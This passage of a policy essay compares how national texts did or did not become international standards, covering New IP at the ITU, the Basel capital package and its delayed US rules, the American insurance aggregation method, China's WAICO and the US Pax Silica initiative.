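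In July 2020 the proposers renamed the project "Future Vertical Communications Networks". The Internet Society describes the change as a response to criticism, but it won over few people. In November the European operators' association, ETNO (2020), declined to support the proposal, arguing that the need for a new protocol still had to be assessed and that responsibility should not move from the IETF and IEEE to the ITU.

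In December 2020, Study Groups 11 and 13 considered whether each should open a "Question", the ITU's term for a working group. *Status update ITU discussions*, a message on a mailing list for European network operators, reports that few members apart from the original proposers spoke in favour, and that the European Commission, all 27 EU member states, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan objected. So did ETNO and the GSMA, to which Chinese operators also belong. The study groups needed consensus to open a Question, and they could not claim it against sustained opposition.

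Zhao had no vote on any of this, because the members of the study groups decide. A Swiss official chaired Study Group 13 and a Russian chaired Study Group 11, so China did not hold the two chairs that mattered most in December. A Chinese chair would probably have made little difference, because a chair can sometimes declare consensus over the objections of one delegation but not over those of 31 governments.

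The Chinese government kept its position throughout, and China has more internet users than any other country. But the proposal lacked support from other members and a finished text, since the proposers were asking the ITU to start designing one. Failed talks would also have suited their opponents well, because everyone would have gone on using protocols that already worked. The proposers therefore had nothing to bargain with.

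### The last Basel package

The Basel Committee finished its response to the 2008 financial crisis in December 2017. Its final package limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Under the "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the committee's standard method. If the standard method gives 1,000 and the bank's models give 600, the bank has to use 725. At the minimum ratio of 8 per cent, it then needs 58 of capital instead of 48.

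American officials had a large part in this. Four US authorities have seats on the committee, and William Coen, who had worked at the Federal Reserve, ran its secretariat. A 2010 American law already set a tougher floor for the largest US banks. American negotiators wanted 75 per cent in the international text, French and German supervisors wanted less, and the final number was close to the American figure.

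The US agencies did not propose their own version until July 2023. According to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent. The banks campaigned hard against it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, promised in September 2024 to cut the increase by about half. He left that post soon after President Trump returned to office, and Michelle Bowman succeeded him.

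In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Together the new proposals would lower capital requirements by about 5 per cent. Bautzer and Wilkes, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026), said risk managers would struggle to get money for the work because the agencies had given banks no deadline for complying. Banking and housing groups then asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

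At the start of December 2026, nine years after American officials helped settle the package in Basel, American banks still did not have to follow it, and the agencies were still preparing the final rules. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that Bowman told Congress that finishing the rules would help banks plan. She intends to finish them by the end of the year, along with changes to the extra capital charge on the largest global banks. CFi.CN reports that the industry expects few changes from the March proposals.

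The missing condition was a home government that kept its position. The text was complete, the other members had agreed to it, and the American market was large, which may even have made the delay worse. Christie describes in *Basel Under Siege* how European banks urged the EU to go slowly in case American deregulation put them at a disadvantage, while American banks made the same argument about Europe. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the part on banks' trading, and Britain postponed that part until 2027.

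Lower capital requirements do not prove that the United States is breaking the agreement. Christie notes that American standards have generally been higher than European ones, and that American banks complain of rules that go beyond Basel's. In 2025 she expected that if Trump eased the rules, he might drop those extras. It is also unclear what consequences a poor grade would have. The committee judged the EU non-compliant in 2014, and the EU kept its seat and much of its approach.

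The Basel text itself did not change when American policy did. This fits the idea that members become attached to a finished text because reopening it would mean repeating years of bargaining, and it counts against the idea that the strongest country behind an international text controls it indefinitely. The AI institutes' network did change its name within about six months of the American institute changing its own, but a name is much easier to change than a capital rule.

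### A separate method for American insurers

In insurance, the Americans faced an international standard they did not want. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which also meets in Basel, decided in 2013 to write capital rules for insurance groups that operate in several countries. Most of the leading members favoured valuing a group's assets and liabilities together, at close to market prices, and then testing them against shocks such as a fall in interest rates.

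American supervisors objected. US states regulate each insurance company separately, with no single regulator for a whole group. Life insurers also promise payments decades ahead, so a small move in interest rates can greatly change the market value of those promises even if nothing has changed for customers. American officials argued that these swings would discourage insurers from selling long-term products.

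They proposed the "aggregation method" instead, which adds up the capital of each company in a group and compares it with the sum of the requirements that local supervisors already impose. Suppose a group owns an American insurer with capital of 300 and a requirement of 150, and a foreign insurer with capital of 200 and a local requirement of 100. The foreign supervisor may demand more than American ones would for the same risk, so the method can scale that requirement down. With a factor of one half, the group has 500 of capital against a requirement of 200, a ratio of 250 per cent. Without it, the ratio would be 200 per cent. The choice of factor can therefore matter as much as a large amount of new capital, as the share clause did for Japanese banks in 1988.

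In 2017 the IAIS agreed to collect data on the American aggregation method while it tested its own standard. In 2019 it began a five-year trial and agreed how to judge whether the two gave comparable results. It found in November 2024 that the aggregation method provided a basis for comparable outcomes, though it wanted the Americans to do more work on interest-rate risk and on how soon supervisors would step in. The IAIS adopted its own standard the next month in Cape Town. In-depth reviews of how members apply it are due to start in 2027.

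A Bank of England official and then a Japanese official held the IAIS's top post, chair of its executive committee, during the trial. But the United States accounts for over 40 per cent of the world's insurance premiums, and a global standard without it would have seemed to have little substance. American policy was also unusually steady. State commissioners, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury negotiated together under presidents of both parties, and a 2018 law directed the federal agencies to seek a common position with the states.

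This was only a partial victory. The IAIS accepted the American text as an equivalent for use in the United States but did not use it as a template for its own standard, and the other members kept the market-based method. American officials had a large market, a steady home government and a worked-out method, but not enough support to make everyone else use it. They won permission to keep using their own method, which may have been all they wanted.

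### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

A government that keeps losing in an existing body can set up a new one. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement on China's behalf in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

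Twenty-nine countries signed that day. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls them all Global South countries, though the term does not usually include Russia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of July, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which brings the total to 37.

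WAICO's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair for everyone. President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organization had not yet settled its leadership and governance when SESEC, the office of an expert whom European standards bodies second to China, published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO's most prominent officials so far are therefore the Chinese leaders who launched it, and it has no chair or secretary-general whose influence anyone could study.

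Accounts differ on whether WAICO will write rules. In 2025, Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a telecom body of former Soviet states, lists the harmonisation of technical standards among WAICO's main functions. But the priorities Chinese officials gave after the signing, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), are to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role. Members would face no unnecessary constraints on their own AI development.

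That assurance probably made signing easier, and it makes WAICO an unlikely place for binding rules. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it may be wrong to start by describing WAICO as a norm-setting body. In her view, it mostly gathers work China already does with individual countries. Norms may spread with Chinese models and equipment rather than through documents. She adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do some good if it encouraged stricter testing.

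Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, gives more weight to the institution because it can train officials, who may then promote Chinese approaches in more influential bodies. China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres, according to Chatham House. The SEC's training courses for foreign regulators are a precedent.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expected China to use WAICO to agree positions with its members and then take them to the UN. China can already do some of this without a new body. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and sovereignty, and China and Zambia co-chair a group of about eighty countries and UN entities on AI capacity-building. Basu also wrote, two months before the signing, that developing countries had not backed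 China's proposed institutions. The 37 signatures have since made that remark out of date, but a country can join a platform for training and technology without adopting China's view of state control.

WAICO has a sizeable group of supporters and a committed home government, in a country with a large market and popular models, but it lacks a text. It could adopt one quickly, since China's 2023 measures on generative AI are public. Some members might find the duty to uphold "core socialist values" hard to adapt, though. Chatham House mentions reports that Beijing may restrict foreigners' access to the weights of Chinese models, the files that let anyone run them. That would make membership less attractive.

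### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the American alternative, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, led the launch. Members sign a non-binding declaration. The State Department coordinates the initiative from Washington, so it has no headquarters of its own.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in total. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The summit also produced a statement in favour of AI growth, which the United States and 34 other countries signed.

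Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Its president went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership on AI, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan evidently did not have to choose between the two bodies, and other middle-sized countries may notice that. If many of them join both, membership will be a poor guide to whose rules a country follows.

Pax Silica does not write AI rules, and its declaration contains little that a regulator could apply, but one of its projects could have a similar effect. On 1 July the State Department offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million for work that includes a system to certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed their shipment. The system will link to customs offices and port operators, starting in Panama, and may later extend to other members. Its designers will have to decide what proof a shipper must supply. If ports across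 two dozen economies then accept only that proof, the design will work much like a technical standard, although no standards body will have voted on it. The project is still a pilot, so this may not happen.

### What the failures lacked

The table compares these cases with three in which a national text did become the basis of an international one. It omits the officials' posts because officials were well placed in nearly all the cases.

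| Case | Home government kept its position | Large market | Support from other members | Finished text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New IP | Yes | Yes | No | No | ITU study groups did not take it up |
| Basel package of 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | EU applied most of it; US rewrote its version |
| American insurance method | Yes | Yes | Only as an exception | Yes | IAIS accepted it for US use |
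| WAICO | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes, 37 signatories | No | No rules yet |
| Pax Silica | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes, 24 signatories | Only a declaration | No rules yet |
| Basel accord of 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after concessions | Yes | Adopted |
| British code for connected devices | Yes | Middling | Yes | Yes | European Standard |
| American draft on AI benchmarks | Yes, on this text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Basis of the network's guidance |

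All three successful cases had a finished text and a home government that kept supporting it. A large market was less essential, since Britain succeeded without one on connected devices. Nor was it enough, since New IP failed despite China's large market. Who held the posts was a weak guide to the result. Chinese nationals held prominent ITU posts when New IP failed, American officials helped write the Basel package that their own country then delayed, and the American insurance method won recognition while British and Japanese officials held the chair.

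There are too few cases here to rank the conditions, and it is easier to see what was missing once the outcome is known. The support column explains especially little, because in a body that works by consensus, support from the other members is nearly the same thing as success, and the question is still why they gave it.

The outcome each group faced without an agreement is a better explanation than the officials' posts for why some rules spread and others did not. Without an agreement, makers of connected devices would have kept their jumble of guidance, and foreign bank supervisors would still have faced the Anglo-American rule. Insurance supervisors would have had a global standard that the largest market ignored, and the opponents of New IP would have kept the existing internet.
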